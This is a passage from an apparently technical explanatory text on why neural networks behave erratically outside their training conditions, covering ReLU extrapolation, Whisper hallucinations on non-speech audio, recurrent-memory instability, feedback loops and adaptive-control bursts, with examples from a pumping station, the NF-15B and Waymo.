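*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's output eventually becomes linear along any straight line outward. A network has a finite number of units and therefore a finite number of linear pieces, each covering a convex region. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, so an input moving outward in a straight line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on the output changes at a constant rate, and unless that rate is zero, its magnitude grows without limit. Rocha and colleagues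 explain that there are no data points that far out to make training add another bend.

A network with two ReLUs is enough to demonstrate the problem. Let x be the scaled strength of the pump's vibration, and suppose that no training input was above 2. The anomaly score is

score = 1.5 × max(0, x − 1) + w × max(0, x − 2).

The second unit gives 0 for every training input, so the value of w has no effect on the network's errors during training. Ordinary training therefore has no reason to change w, which may keep the random value it had at the start. Here are the scores for two possible values:

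| Input x | Score if w = 1.5 | Score if w = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 1.5 |

Both networks give identical scores on all the training data. With an alarm threshold of 2, the network with w = 1.5 raises an alarm for every window with x above about 2.17, even if the vibration comes from harmless roadworks outside. The network with w = −1.5 never raises an alarm, even if vibration is destroying the pump. The engineers cannot find out which network they have by testing it on data from the training range.

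*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that for any limited range of training data, infinitely many processes agree as closely as one likes within the range and differ by any amount outside it. More data from the same range would therefore not identify the right process. In the paper's example, a polynomial can match a sine wave almost perfectly between −π and π, but outside that range the wave keeps repeating and the polynomial quickly diverges from it. To choose between them, engineers need data from outside the range or some knowledge of the process, such as that it repeats.

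### High confidence far from the data

A classifier, which chooses between categories, gives each category k a score f<sub>k</sub>. It usually converts the scores into confidences with the softmax formula:

confidence in k = e<sup>f<sub>k</sub></sup> / (e<sup>f<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>f<sub>2</sub></sup> + …).

The confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a network has two categories, "healthy" and "faulty", and on the outermost piece the score for "faulty" exceeds the score for "healthy" by an amount that starts at zero and grows by 0.5 for each unit the input moves outward. After one unit the difference is 0.5 and the confidence in "faulty" is 62 per cent. After ten units the difference is 5 and the confidence is 99.3 per cent, and after 20 units the confidence is 99.995 per cent. The confidence keeps rising as the input moves further from the training data.

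Hein and colleagues prove that in practically all ReLU classifiers, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers makes the confidence in one category approach 100 per cent. The theorem needs only the mild condition that, on the outermost linear piece of the network's function, no two categories have scores that change at identical rates in response to every input variable. An operator therefore cannot catch such inputs by rejecting low-confidence answers.

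The researchers tested the theorem by multiplying random-noise images by increasing factors until a classifier reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was only 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits. For three classifiers of other pictures, the median was between 8.1 and 28.1.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum and cannot be multiplied without limit. Most sensors have a maximum reading too. But when Hein and colleagues cut the multiplied noise back to the permitted brightness, at least 98.7 per cent of the images still received a confidence above 95 per cent. A raw reading within the sensor's limit can also become very large when scaled. If an accelerometer's readings had a standard deviation of 0.05 g in training, a reading at its maximum of 4 g would be about 80 standard deviations from the average.

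Special training reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers trained new classifiers to give low confidence on noise, including noise they had altered to provoke high confidence. The share of confident answers on the cut-back noise fell to 0 per cent for the digits, but only to about 50 per cent for pictures of house numbers. Even the digit classifier reached 99.9 per cent confidence when the noise was multiplied by a large enough factor, with a median of about 3,000 trillion. No working sensor will produce values that large, so that classifier was much safer in practice.

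### Drift towards a constant

Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs often have a milder effect. They tested networks on eight datasets, mostly images but also product reviews, and measured how easily a simple model could tell the new inputs from the training data. The easier they were to tell apart, the closer the networks' outputs usually came to a single constant, which was often near the best guess available without any input. For a network that minimises squared error, that guess is the average answer in the training data, and for a classifier it is each category's share of the training data.

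The likely mechanism is that the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks from layer to layer. After training, each layer's weights respond strongly to a few patterns common in the training data, and an unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly. This leaves mostly the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best guess.

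In a monitoring system, a constant output could hide a serious failure. If one training window in 1,000 contained a fault, the constant is a fault probability of 0.1 per cent. The network could therefore rate a pump that breaks down in an entirely new way as almost certainly healthy.

Engineers can sometimes arrange for a safer constant. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 point for naming the right category out of ten, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The average reward for naming any particular category is

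0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

which is worse than 0. So as the images became stranger and the predictions drifted towards these averages, the system declined to answer more often. An ordinary classifier almost never declined. At the pumping station, the equivalent of declining could be a request for a technician to listen to the pump.

Outputs do not always drift towards the constant. They did not do so for images that the researchers had deliberately altered to mislead the network. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised them instead. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A network that monitors vibration might similarly treat a new kind of electrical noise as a sign of bearing wear.

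The growth in the theorem and the drift in these experiments mostly involve different changes to the input. The theorem applies when an input keeps getting larger in one direction. The Fahrenheit error at the pumping station is close to this, since one scaled input jumps to 9.6 while the others stay the same. The drift towards a constant occurs with inputs made up of many numbers, such as images, when the pattern changes but each number stays within its usual limits. A replacement pump that vibrates about as strongly as the old one but in a different pattern would be more like this. The drift is only a tendency, and Kang and colleagues prove part of their explanation for simplified networks with inputs of limited size.

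A network's response to extreme inputs also depends on its design. Many networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread, removing much of the information about how large the input was. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network within a limit, however extreme the input, if training has run to completion. Without this step, some training data make the output grow without limit.

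Real networks have a finite width, so Ziomek and colleagues also trained small ones with two layers of 128 units on simple curves. Beyond the training data, the standard network continued the trend at the edge in a straight line, while the networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. A limited output can still be wrong, though, and the limit may be well above the alarm threshold. The researchers give the example of a robot arm whose camera receives brighter light than in training. If the network responds with extreme voltages, the arm becomes dangerous. Layer normalisation could make the voltages less extreme, but they might still move the arm in the wrong direction.

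### A robot with its feet off the ground

A video that spread online in July 2025 shows an H1, a 47-kilogram humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, thrashing its limbs while hanging from a crane. The whole apparatus then crashed to the ground and narrowly missed the technicians, as Ngo (2025) reports in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*. The robot's handlers worked for REK, a company that organises robot fights. One of them, Cix Liv, later blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground."

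A policy that keeps a robot upright normally trains with the robot's feet on the floor, where pushing down with one leg tilts the body in a predictable way. Running the same policy with the robot off the floor would be a clear example of distribution shift. The same push then swings the leg and does little to correct the tilt, and the policy may respond to the remaining error with larger and larger movements.

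But this explanation comes only from Liv. According to Ngo, nobody had independently verified the video, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, does not confirm the explanation, because its summary is AI-generated and gives no cause. Neither account mentions logs from the robot or an attempt to repeat the test. Ngo also reports that another H1 had thrashed while hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory that May. This makes Liv's explanation somewhat more plausible, but the two robots may have had different faults.

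### Speech recognisers that invent text

Speech recognition provides much better evidence, because researchers can run thousands of recordings through the same network and count the errors. Most of the recent experiments use Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Whisper generates its transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on both the audio and the text so far. If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty.

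*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech, including animal sounds, machines, noise and silence. The model produced text for 40.3 per cent of them. About a quarter of these transcripts were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". The paper attributes such phrases largely to training on video transcripts.

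Whisper's output here looks rather like the drift towards a constant. When the audio contains little usable information, Whisper often outputs phrases that were common in training. But the resemblance is loose, because the clips also produced 41,231 different texts. In about 9 per cent of the invented transcripts, Whisper repeated the same fragment many times.

How often Whisper invented text depended heavily on the length of the recording. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds, many of which had already caused invented text. Whisper invented text for 52 per cent of the one-second versions, 12 per cent of the ten-second versions and 62 per cent of the 30-second versions. The same sound often led to different text at different lengths. An operator who changes the length of the recordings sent to a network may therefore change its error rate, even if the microphone and model stay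 the same.

Non-speech sounds can also spoil the transcript of speech. Researchers took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added non-speech sounds before or after the speech. They detected invented or repeated text in 0.3 per cent of the results with one second of added sound, and in 44.5 per cent with 30 seconds. This matters for industrial sites, where recordings include stretches of only noise or silence (*Calm-Whisper*, 2025).

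In newer tests, the rate varied widely with the type of sound. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that large-v3 invented text for 76 per cent of the clips in a collection of urban noise, 44 per cent in one of environmental sounds and 21 per cent in one of mixed sound events. An idling engine was transcribed as "so", a jackhammer as "thank you" and a car horn as "the train is coming up". The small version of Whisper did better than large-v3 on the urban noise, inventing text for only 12 per cent of the clips.

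These results came with Whisper's built-in safeguard turned on. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and the software discards the text if the estimate is above 0.6. The model has therefore had some training in detecting silence and noise. But the part of the network that writes the text also makes this estimate, so the same unfamiliar sound can cause errors in both.

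Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tried to correct the estimate inside the network. They compared its internal values on clips without speech that led to invented text and on those that led to an empty transcript, and identified the main directions in which the two groups differed. During inference, they removed the component of the internal values along those directions. When they did this for every recording, the rate on the urban noise fell from 76 to 0.9 per cent, but the system also discarded 10.5 per cent of the recordings in a test set of clear speech. When they limited the correction to recordings that Whisper already gave at least a slight probability of containing no speech, the rate on the urban noise was 2.7 per cent and the system discarded 2.9 per cent of the clear speech recordings.

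Retraining is another option. *Calm-Whisper* reports that adjusting part of the model reduced invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80 per cent with no loss of accuracy on speech. But an operator may not need to change the network at all. Barański and colleagues put a separate speech detector in front of Whisper, so that only the parts with speech reached it. On speech mixed with other sounds, the number of word errors fell from 105 per cent of the words actually spoken to 8 per cent. (The figure can exceed 100 because each invented word counts as an error.)

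The separate detector that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested left invented text on an average of 5.2 per cent of clips across their three collections, compared with 4.1 per cent for their own more selective method. But it discarded no genuine speech, and the transcripts of that speech contained fewer errors than those of unmodified Whisper. The separate detector is probably the better choice for most operators, especially since they can replace or adjust it without changing the recogniser.

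## Feedback through memory, surroundings and learning

Whisper writes each piece of a transcript partly from the text it has already produced, so one invented phrase can lead to another. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects its later input, memory or weights. Loops make erratic output harder to trace because the error can outlast its cause. A glitch that lasts a tenth of a second may start an error that is still growing five minutes later, when every sensor reading is normal again.

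### How memory amplifies a disturbance

A recurrent network updates its recurrent state at every time step, using the previous state and the new input. The simplest version stores a single number:

h(t) = a·h(t−1) + x(t)

Here h is the state, x is the input, and the gain a determines how much of the old state carries over. Suppose one disturbance changes the state by 1 and there is no further input. After 350 steps, the remaining change is a<sup>350</sup>. With a gain of 0.98, the change is 0.0008, so the disturbance has practically vanished. With a gain of 1.02, it is about 1,020.

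If the anomaly score at the pumping station worked like this, with a gain of 1.02 and one step a second, a slammed door that added 0.01 to the score would push it past the alarm threshold of 3.72 after 299 seconds. The score would then keep doubling every 35 seconds. An engineer who examined the readings from the minute before the first alarm would not find the cause, because the door slammed five minutes before the alarm.

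A gain slightly below 1 can also turn a small sensor offset into a large error. If the input x is constant, the state settles at x/(1 − a), where a is the gain. That is 50 times the input for a gain of 0.98 and 500 times for a gain of 0.998. At the higher gain, an offset that adds 0.01 to each input eventually raises the score by 5. Designers cannot simply choose a small gain, because a gain close to 1 lets the network remember earlier inputs. A disturbance takes 34 steps to halve at 0.98 and 346 steps at 0.998.

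Real networks store many numbers and update them with a more complicated function, φ. The condition that replaces a gain below 1 is contraction. For any two states h and h′ and any input x,

‖φ(h, x) − φ(h′, x)‖ ≤ L‖h − h′‖, with L < 1.

The double bars denote the size of a difference. If two copies of the network start with different memories and receive the same inputs, each step shrinks the difference between their memories to at most L times what it was. After t steps, it is at most L<sup>t</sup> times its original size, so any disturbance to the memory fades.

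Computing L exactly is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is efficient for every network. Engineers can calculate an upper bound instead. The norm of a layer, ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and a ReLU never stretches one. For layers with ReLUs between them, therefore,

L ≤ ‖W<sub>1</sub>‖ × ‖W<sub>2</sub>‖ × … × ‖W<sub>l</sub>‖.

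If every norm is below 1, the network is stable. But the bound is usually far too strict, because L reaches it only when each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose a state has two numbers. One layer doubles the first number and divides the second by four, and the next layer divides the first by four and doubles the second. Both layers have a norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they halve both numbers, so L is 0.5.

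### A video denoiser that failed without warning

Tanay, Sootla and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing*, showed that a recurrent network can fail suddenly. They retrained an existing network that removes noise from video and ran it on four sequences of 1,600 frames, each about a minute long. It worked well for 200 to 1,500 frames, depending on the sequence. Then patches of bright colour appeared at random places and grew until they covered the picture, and the network never recovered by itself.

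Researchers typically train such networks on sequences of ten frames or fewer, so neither training nor a short test would reveal the problem. Tanay and colleagues trained six more denoisers on seven-frame sequences and tested each on two and a half hours of video, resetting the memory to zero after every failure. Three of the six failed. One usually failed within 75 frames, but another sometimes ran for more than 5,700 frames (almost four minutes) before failing.

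The norms of the layers were typically around 6 in all six networks, so they don't distinguish the good networks from the bad. For a network with ten such layers inside the loop, the bound on L is about 60 million, yet one network of this kind completed the whole video without a failure.

The researchers searched for a bad sequence rather than waiting for one to turn up. They started with 81 small frames of random noise. A program calculated how changing each pixel would affect the size of the output at the middle frame, adjusted all the pixels to make that output larger, and repeated this 1,000 times. The researchers then checked the output over the 40 frames after the middle one. If it kept growing, the network was certainly unstable. If it returned to normal, the network was probably stable, although the search could have missed a bad sequence. The results matched those of the long video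 for all six networks.

Tanay and colleagues then tried two remedies on the network that failed most quickly. The hard constraint limits the norm of every layer. Norms below 1 guarantee stability, and the researchers tested the boundary value of 1. The soft constraint, which does not guarantee stability, allows a norm of 2 but trains each layer to stretch strongly in only a few directions, so that successive layers are less likely to stretch the same one. For comparison, the researchers tried multiplying the memory by 0.55 at each step. The scores below measure picture quality on the seventh frame in decibels, and higher is better.

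| Version of the network | Quality (dB) | Stable in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 35.74 | No |
| Memory multiplied by 0.55 | 34.62 | Yes |
| Hard constraint | 35.31 | Yes |
| Soft constraint | 35.59 | Yes |

The hard constraint reduces performance by 0.43 dB, which corresponds to about 10 per cent more squared error, while the soft one adds about 3.5 per cent. Tanay and colleagues recommend the hard version where safety is at stake, and the extra error seems acceptable for a machine that could hurt someone. Forcing the output into a fixed range can't replace these constraints, because an unstable network would then get stuck at the limit.

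### Longer runs in newer networks

Memory can also fail without growing out of control. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied language models that compress everything they have read into a recurrent state. In one model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), the spread of the numbers in the state was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. Such models often predict much worse on sequences longer than those they trained on.

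The researchers attribute this to states that the model never encountered in training. This distribution shift occurs inside the network, so it can happen while the external input stays ordinary. The size of the values in the state does not explain the failures on its own, because a retrained version had even larger values at almost every position and still predicted well. To retrain the model, the researchers started each training sequence with the memory left over from a different text instead of an empty memory. After 500 steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training, models handled sequences of 128,000 tokens.

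Training on longer sequences may not be enough for every network. Tanay and colleagues trained a very small denoiser on sequences of up to 56 frames, and it still failed. Its memory probably amplified disturbances, a different problem from reaching unfamiliar states. With either problem, an hour's test is weak evidence of how a network will behave over a month.

An experiment in *BASE* (2026) separates errors that build up in memory from errors caused by missing information. The network animates a talking figure from speech, and its movements were less realistic when it ran live than when it had the whole recording. When the researchers replaced its record of its own past movements with real human movements once a second, the error fell from 0.464 to 0.158. Giving the network 20 seconds of future speech instead left the error about the same, at 0.477. Most of the loss in realism therefore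 came from errors in the network's record of its own movements. This correction can't be used in service, because there are no real movements to copy in.

Resetting the memory is an alternative, but it discards useful information. *FILT3R* (2026) tested this on networks that build a three-dimensional model of a scene from video. Resetting one network every 100 frames reduced the drift between resets but risked a jump in scale at each one. After 800 frames, its error in estimating the camera's path was 0.221, against 0.107 for a network that kept its memory and adjusted how strongly new frames could change it. *Rethinking the State Update Gate for Long-Sequence Recurrent 3D Reconstruction* (2026) also adjusted the updates in an existing network. The original network's error grew by 67 per cent between runs of 300 and 500 frames, while the modified version's error stayed almost level.

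Speech recognisers can also make errors whether their memory is kept or cleared. In *Beyond Fresh Starts*, Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf (2026) found that long silences degrade recognisers that process speech as it arrives. Many systems therefore clear the memory each time a speaker finishes, which makes the first words of the next turn harder to recognise. Keeping selected context reduced errors on those words by 15 to 21 per cent on average.

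A network can also keep its memory and regularly correct it against something reliable. *Accelerating Video Inverse Problem Solvers with Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2026) restored a damaged 960-frame video in chunks and compared the result with the actual measurements at every seventh chunk, which prevented visible drift. *LPM* (2026) first restores widely spaced frames together, then uses them as fixed points for the frames in between. In *LongStream* (2026), a network that estimates a camera's path had an error of 20.8 metres after a 561-metre drive. Periodically refreshing its memory and limiting how far back the memory reached cut the error to 3.8 metres.

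Networks running on live sensor data have an advantage here because they receive a new measurement at every step. But the measurement only helps if it has enough influence compared with the memory.

Even small rounding differences can grow in a feedback loop. *MLVC* (2026) describes a video-compression network that runs on both the sender's and the receiver's device, each with its own memory. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the two memories drift further apart unless they are regularly synchronised. For networks that generate video, *Stable Video Infinity* (2025) collects the errors a network makes and trains it to continue correctly from inputs that contain them.

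### Language models that repeat themselves

A language model's memory includes its own output, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. That is how Whisper could get stuck repeating a single fragment.

Suppose a model writes the shift log at the pumping station. It reads only the last 1,000 tokens and receives no new sensor data, and the software always chooses the most probable token. If those 1,000 tokens are all repetitions of "Pressure normal." and the model writes the sentence again, its input is unchanged. The same input gives the same output, so the model will keep writing "Pressure normal." until someone intervenes, even if a pipe bursts.

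Choosing tokens with some randomness lets the model leave the loop, but perhaps not quickly. If it has a 10 per cent chance of leaving after each sentence, it writes nine more repetitions on average, and if the chance is 1 per cent, it writes 99. The chance often falls as the repetitions accumulate, because language models tend to continue patterns in their input.

Many programs reduce the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This works for stories but is risky for a log, because a healthy pump has normal pressure every hour and the penalty could push the model to report something else. It is safer to remove the loop by generating each entry from the current sensor readings, without including earlier entries in the model's input.

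### Loops through the surroundings

A feedback loop can also pass through the physical world. When a policy moves a robot's arm, the arm's new position becomes part of the policy's next input. This feedback usually makes control work, because it lets the policy correct its mistakes. But if the readings arrive late, the policy corrects the same mistakes again.

Suppose the pumping station gets a second network, which adjusts the pump once a minute to keep the water at a target level. At each step it removes the whole error in its latest reading. With an up-to-date reading, an error of 10 cm would be gone after one minute. Now let the readings be two minutes old. The error e then follows

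e(t+1) = e(t) − e(t−2).

If the water suddenly rises 10 cm above the target, the errors from that minute on are

10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, 40.

For two minutes the network does nothing, because its readings come from before the rise. Then it removes 10 cm of water three times. After ten minutes the water is 40 cm too high, and the swings keep growing. The sensor is accurate, and each command would have been right for the reading that prompted it, so an engineer who checks the commands one by one may find no fault.

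The loop is stable if the network corrects a small enough part of the error at each step. If the readings are d steps old and the network removes a fraction k of the error each time, the oscillation dies away when k is below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), with the angle in radians.

| Age of the readings (steps) | Largest stable correction per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200% of the error |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 62% |
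| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 15% |

A policy that works in simulation can therefore start thrashing when a slower network connection adds a few steps of delay. A change in how strongly the machine responds also changes k, with a similar effect. If Liv's account of the H1 is right, lifting the robot's feet off the ground changed its response to every push.

### Machines that set each other off

In a fleet, one machine's output can become another machine's input. In the summer of 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis began honking at each other in a San Francisco car park. A neighbour told the Los Angeles Times in *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) that the honking happened at all hours and often woke him. According to the company's statement in Engadget, Waymo had recently introduced a feature that made its cars honk when another car reversed too close to them. The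 company said the feature worked well in city traffic, but it had not expected the honking to happen so often in its own car parks.

A Waymo car on a city street only occasionally has another car backing towards it, but in the car park dozens of manoeuvres took place in a small space, and the cars involved all had the same feature. Waymo said it had updated the software, but NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reported that the honking had started on 28 July and continued after at least two updates.

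This may not have been a runaway loop. The reports describe reversing cars that caused honks, but not honks that caused more honks, and they do not suggest that a neural network made the decision. In a fleet where each alert triggers an average of R further alerts, and R is below 1, one original alert leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) alerts, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. When R reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. Adding machines to a site can raise R even if the software on each machine stays the same, so a test with one machine cannot reveal the problem.

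Machines can also affect each other through the people who supervise them. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation to the people supervising them. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily paused the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park.

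A backlog can grow quickly even when requests arrive only slightly faster than staff can answer them. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, 120 are waiting after an hour, and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front. If the waiting cars then make traffic more difficult, which leads to more requests, this creates a feedback loop. In its account, Waymo confirmed that delays contributed to congestion but did not mention whether congestion produced further requests. The company has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

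### How learning in service can go wrong

Some networks keep changing their weights while in use, for example to adapt to wear. This creates a feedback loop through the weights, because the network's errors determine what it learns, which in turn determines its later errors. The loop can act so slowly that nobody notices it for hours. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described this slow drift as a new kind of instability that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

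Take a system with one weight, θ, which predicts the pumping station's vibration as θ times the pump's load, w. The true weight is 1, but the accelerometer has a small offset, so it measures w + 0.03. Once a second, the system calculates its error and adjusts the weight:

e = θw − measured vibration

θ ← θ − γ·e·w

The learning rate γ is 0.5. This is the ordinary gradient rule, which moves the weight in the direction that reduces the squared error.

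At night the pump idles with a load of 0.01, and the accelerometer measures 0.04. A weight of 4 would predict this reading exactly, so the rule moves the weight from 1 towards 4. Each second it closes only γw², or 0.005 per cent, of the remaining gap. After eight hours the weight is 3.29 and the size of the error has fallen from 0.03 to 0.007, so an operator who watches the error would conclude that the system is improving.

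In the morning the load rises to 1. The system predicts 3.29, the accelerometer measures 1.03, and the error jumps to 2.26, about 75 times the largest error of the night. Because the input is now large, the error halves every second and is below 0.03 again after seven seconds. The burst has supplied the data the system needed to correct itself, so an engineer who inspects the weights an hour later will find nothing wrong with them.

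Anderson described bursts of this kind in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). Persistent excitation means that the inputs keep varying enough to determine every weight. A large input isn't always enough to meet this condition. If two inputs always rise and fall together, the error depends only on their combined effect, so one weight can drift up while the other drifts down. This drift causes a burst when the inputs stop moving together.

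Tsakalis (1997) proves in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that a smaller disturbance does not necessarily make the worst burst smaller. In this result, the worst burst depends on the range of weights the system permits and on the size of the input. At the station, a better accelerometer with an offset of only 0.003 would still pull the weight towards 4 if the idle load were 0.001. The drift would take a hundred times as long, but given enough time the burst would be nearly the same size.

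The consequences are worse when the learning system also controls the machine. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, analysed a simple controller that tries to hold an output y at a target r. Its weight θ changes by the rule

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + μ·y(t−1)·(y(t) − r) / (1 + y(t−1)²),

where μ is the learning rate and the denominator prevents large outputs from causing enormous changes. If p is the difference between θ and its ideal value, and d is a constant disturbance, the output follows

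y(t+1) = −p·y(t) + r + d.

This has the same form as the equation for memory, with −p as the gain. While p lies between −1 and 1, disturbances die away. If the target is zero, the output hardly varies and the disturbance slowly pushes p upwards. With d = 0.01 and μ = 1, p takes roughly 23,000 steps to go from 0 to 1, or six and a half hours at one step a second. Once p passes 1, the output swings back and forth with growing amplitude. The larger outputs then drive p back down, the oscillation dies away, and the drift begins again. An operator would record short bursts of strong oscillation separated by long calm periods. España and Praly found that this can also happen with a constant nonzero target if it is too small compared with the disturbance.

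### Remedies for drifting weights

A dead zone stops the learning whenever the error is small. If the system at the station ignores errors below 0.05, its weight stays at 1 all night and there is no burst in the morning. But if the pump wears overnight and the true weight rises to 2, the error at the idle load is only 0.04, so the system keeps its weight at 1 until morning, when the error jumps to 1.03. Tsakalis proves that dead zones offer no general protection against such bursts when the true weights can change. In his simulation of an unchanging machine, a dead zone greatly reduced the bursts but made the errors larger when the input was strong.

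Leakage pulls the weights a little towards a fixed value at every step. If the station's system pulls the weight towards zero, removing 0.1 per cent of it each second, the weight falls to 0.19 overnight and the morning error is −0.84. If it instead pulls the weight towards 1, the value from the original training, the weight stays at 1.14 and the error is only 0.11. However, the system can then never fully adapt to a real change.

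A simpler option is to limit the weight. If it has to stay between 0.5 and 2, it stops at 2 during the night, and the morning error is 0.97 instead of 2.26. Narrower limits make the bursts smaller but leave less room to adapt. Tsakalis also tested a method that narrows the permitted range automatically as data rule out some weights. The method reduced later bursts without the larger errors of the dead zone, but it needs a reliable upper limit on the disturbance at every moment.

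None of these methods can determine whether the system should adapt, so a monitoring network that keeps learning may come to treat the vibration of a worn bearing as normal.

### NASA's adaptive fighter

NASA tested a neural network that learned in flight on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The network adjusted the flight controls and was meant to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes flights in which the control system froze the left stabilator, one of two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch (nose up or down) and roll. A pitch command then produced half the expected effect and also rolled the aircraft.

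The network had separate parts for pitch, roll and yaw (turning left or right), each of which multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results. Eighty times a second, it updated the weights by the rule

dW/dt = −G(U<sub>err</sub>B + L|U<sub>err</sub>|W).

W stands for the weights, B for the inputs, U<sub>err</sub> for the control error and G for the learning rate. The L term is a form of leakage that acts only when there is an error. The engineers also limited the weights and added dead zones 20 per cent larger than the errors of a healthy aircraft in simulated manoeuvres.

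Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. The network generally improved the pitch response. For one pilot in one test, it also reduced the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent. But the other pilot had a side-to-side oscillation in two of his three tests with the network on, and rated the roll handling 7 in both. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response, so the pilot becomes part of a delayed feedback loop.

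Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem by putting the weights recorded in one of these flights into a mathematical model of the aircraft. The largest contribution came from a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch controls. It had grown to reduce the unwanted pitching, but it also disturbed the roll response. In the model, changing another weight from −0.15 to −0.50 restored the normal response. The network could have made that change itself, but the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation, so the safeguard against learning from small errors blocked the correction.

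*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports another feedback loop in the same design. One of the network's inputs was the output of a conventional error-correcting controller. This input usually had the same sign as the error that drove the learning, so its weight tended to grow in only one direction. Signals between the network and the flight computer also arrived 50 to 63 milliseconds late. When the pilot moved the stick, the delay created an error that no weight could remove, and the weight grew. The larger weight made the controls respond more strongly, which eventually caused oscillation. The oscillation increased the error, which made the weight grow even faster. The oscillation could continue after the pilot stopped moving the stick.

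The redesigned network no longer received the controller's output. It learned more slowly during large, rapid manoeuvres, and its weights decayed slightly at every step. The engineers also replaced the separate dead zones for each input with one per axis, and changed the yaw control. With the stabilator frozen, pilots gave precise formation flying an average rating of 4 without a network, 5 with the old one and 3 with the new one. In a test of rolling from side to side, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees a second without a network, the same or worse with the old one, and 7 with the new one.

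These averages come from few flights, and pilots also learn. One pilot had rated the frozen stabilator 5 on his first attempt without the network and 3 on a later one. Because the engineers made five changes together, it is impossible to tell from the flights how much each change helped. Still, the recorded weights and the model give a much clearer explanation than ratings alone could.

The original design also came with a mathematical proof that its errors and weights would stay within limits, but an aircraft can oscillate badly within such limits. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that the old network made an artificially destabilised aircraft more stable, but that its weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring.

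### Adapting without correct answers

The NF-15B's control system could measure error by comparing the aircraft's response with the intended one. A classifier in service usually has no correct answer to compare with, because nobody labels its inputs. Some methods therefore adjust the weights to make the network's answers more confident, on the assumption that confident answers are more often right. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy, −Σp ln p, where p is the confidence in each category. An answer of 70 per cent "green glass" and 30 per cent "brown glass" has an entropy of 0.61, and an answer of 100 per cent "green glass" has an entropy of zero.

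The network sorting bottles on the recycling belt can reach zero entropy by labelling every bottle "green glass" with complete confidence, which gives it the same entropy score as a perfect network. Each update can also reinforce the last. If a change in the lighting makes a few brown bottles look green, the update makes the network more confident about those mistakes, and the adjusted weights then misclassify more brown bottles.

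Engineers can restrict learning to a few weights or regularly restore the original weights, though restoring them also erases anything useful the network has learned since. They can also reward the network for using all its categories, but this causes other errors when the inputs all belong to one category, such as when a lorry delivers only green bottles.

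## Faults in the hardware and software that run the network

A well-trained network with correct inputs can still give wrong answers if there is a fault in the chip that stores its weights and does the arithmetic, or in the several layers of software that tell the chip which operations to perform. Hardware and software faults can both produce wrong results without raising an error message. When the hardware does this, engineers call it silent data corruption.

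### What one flipped bit can do

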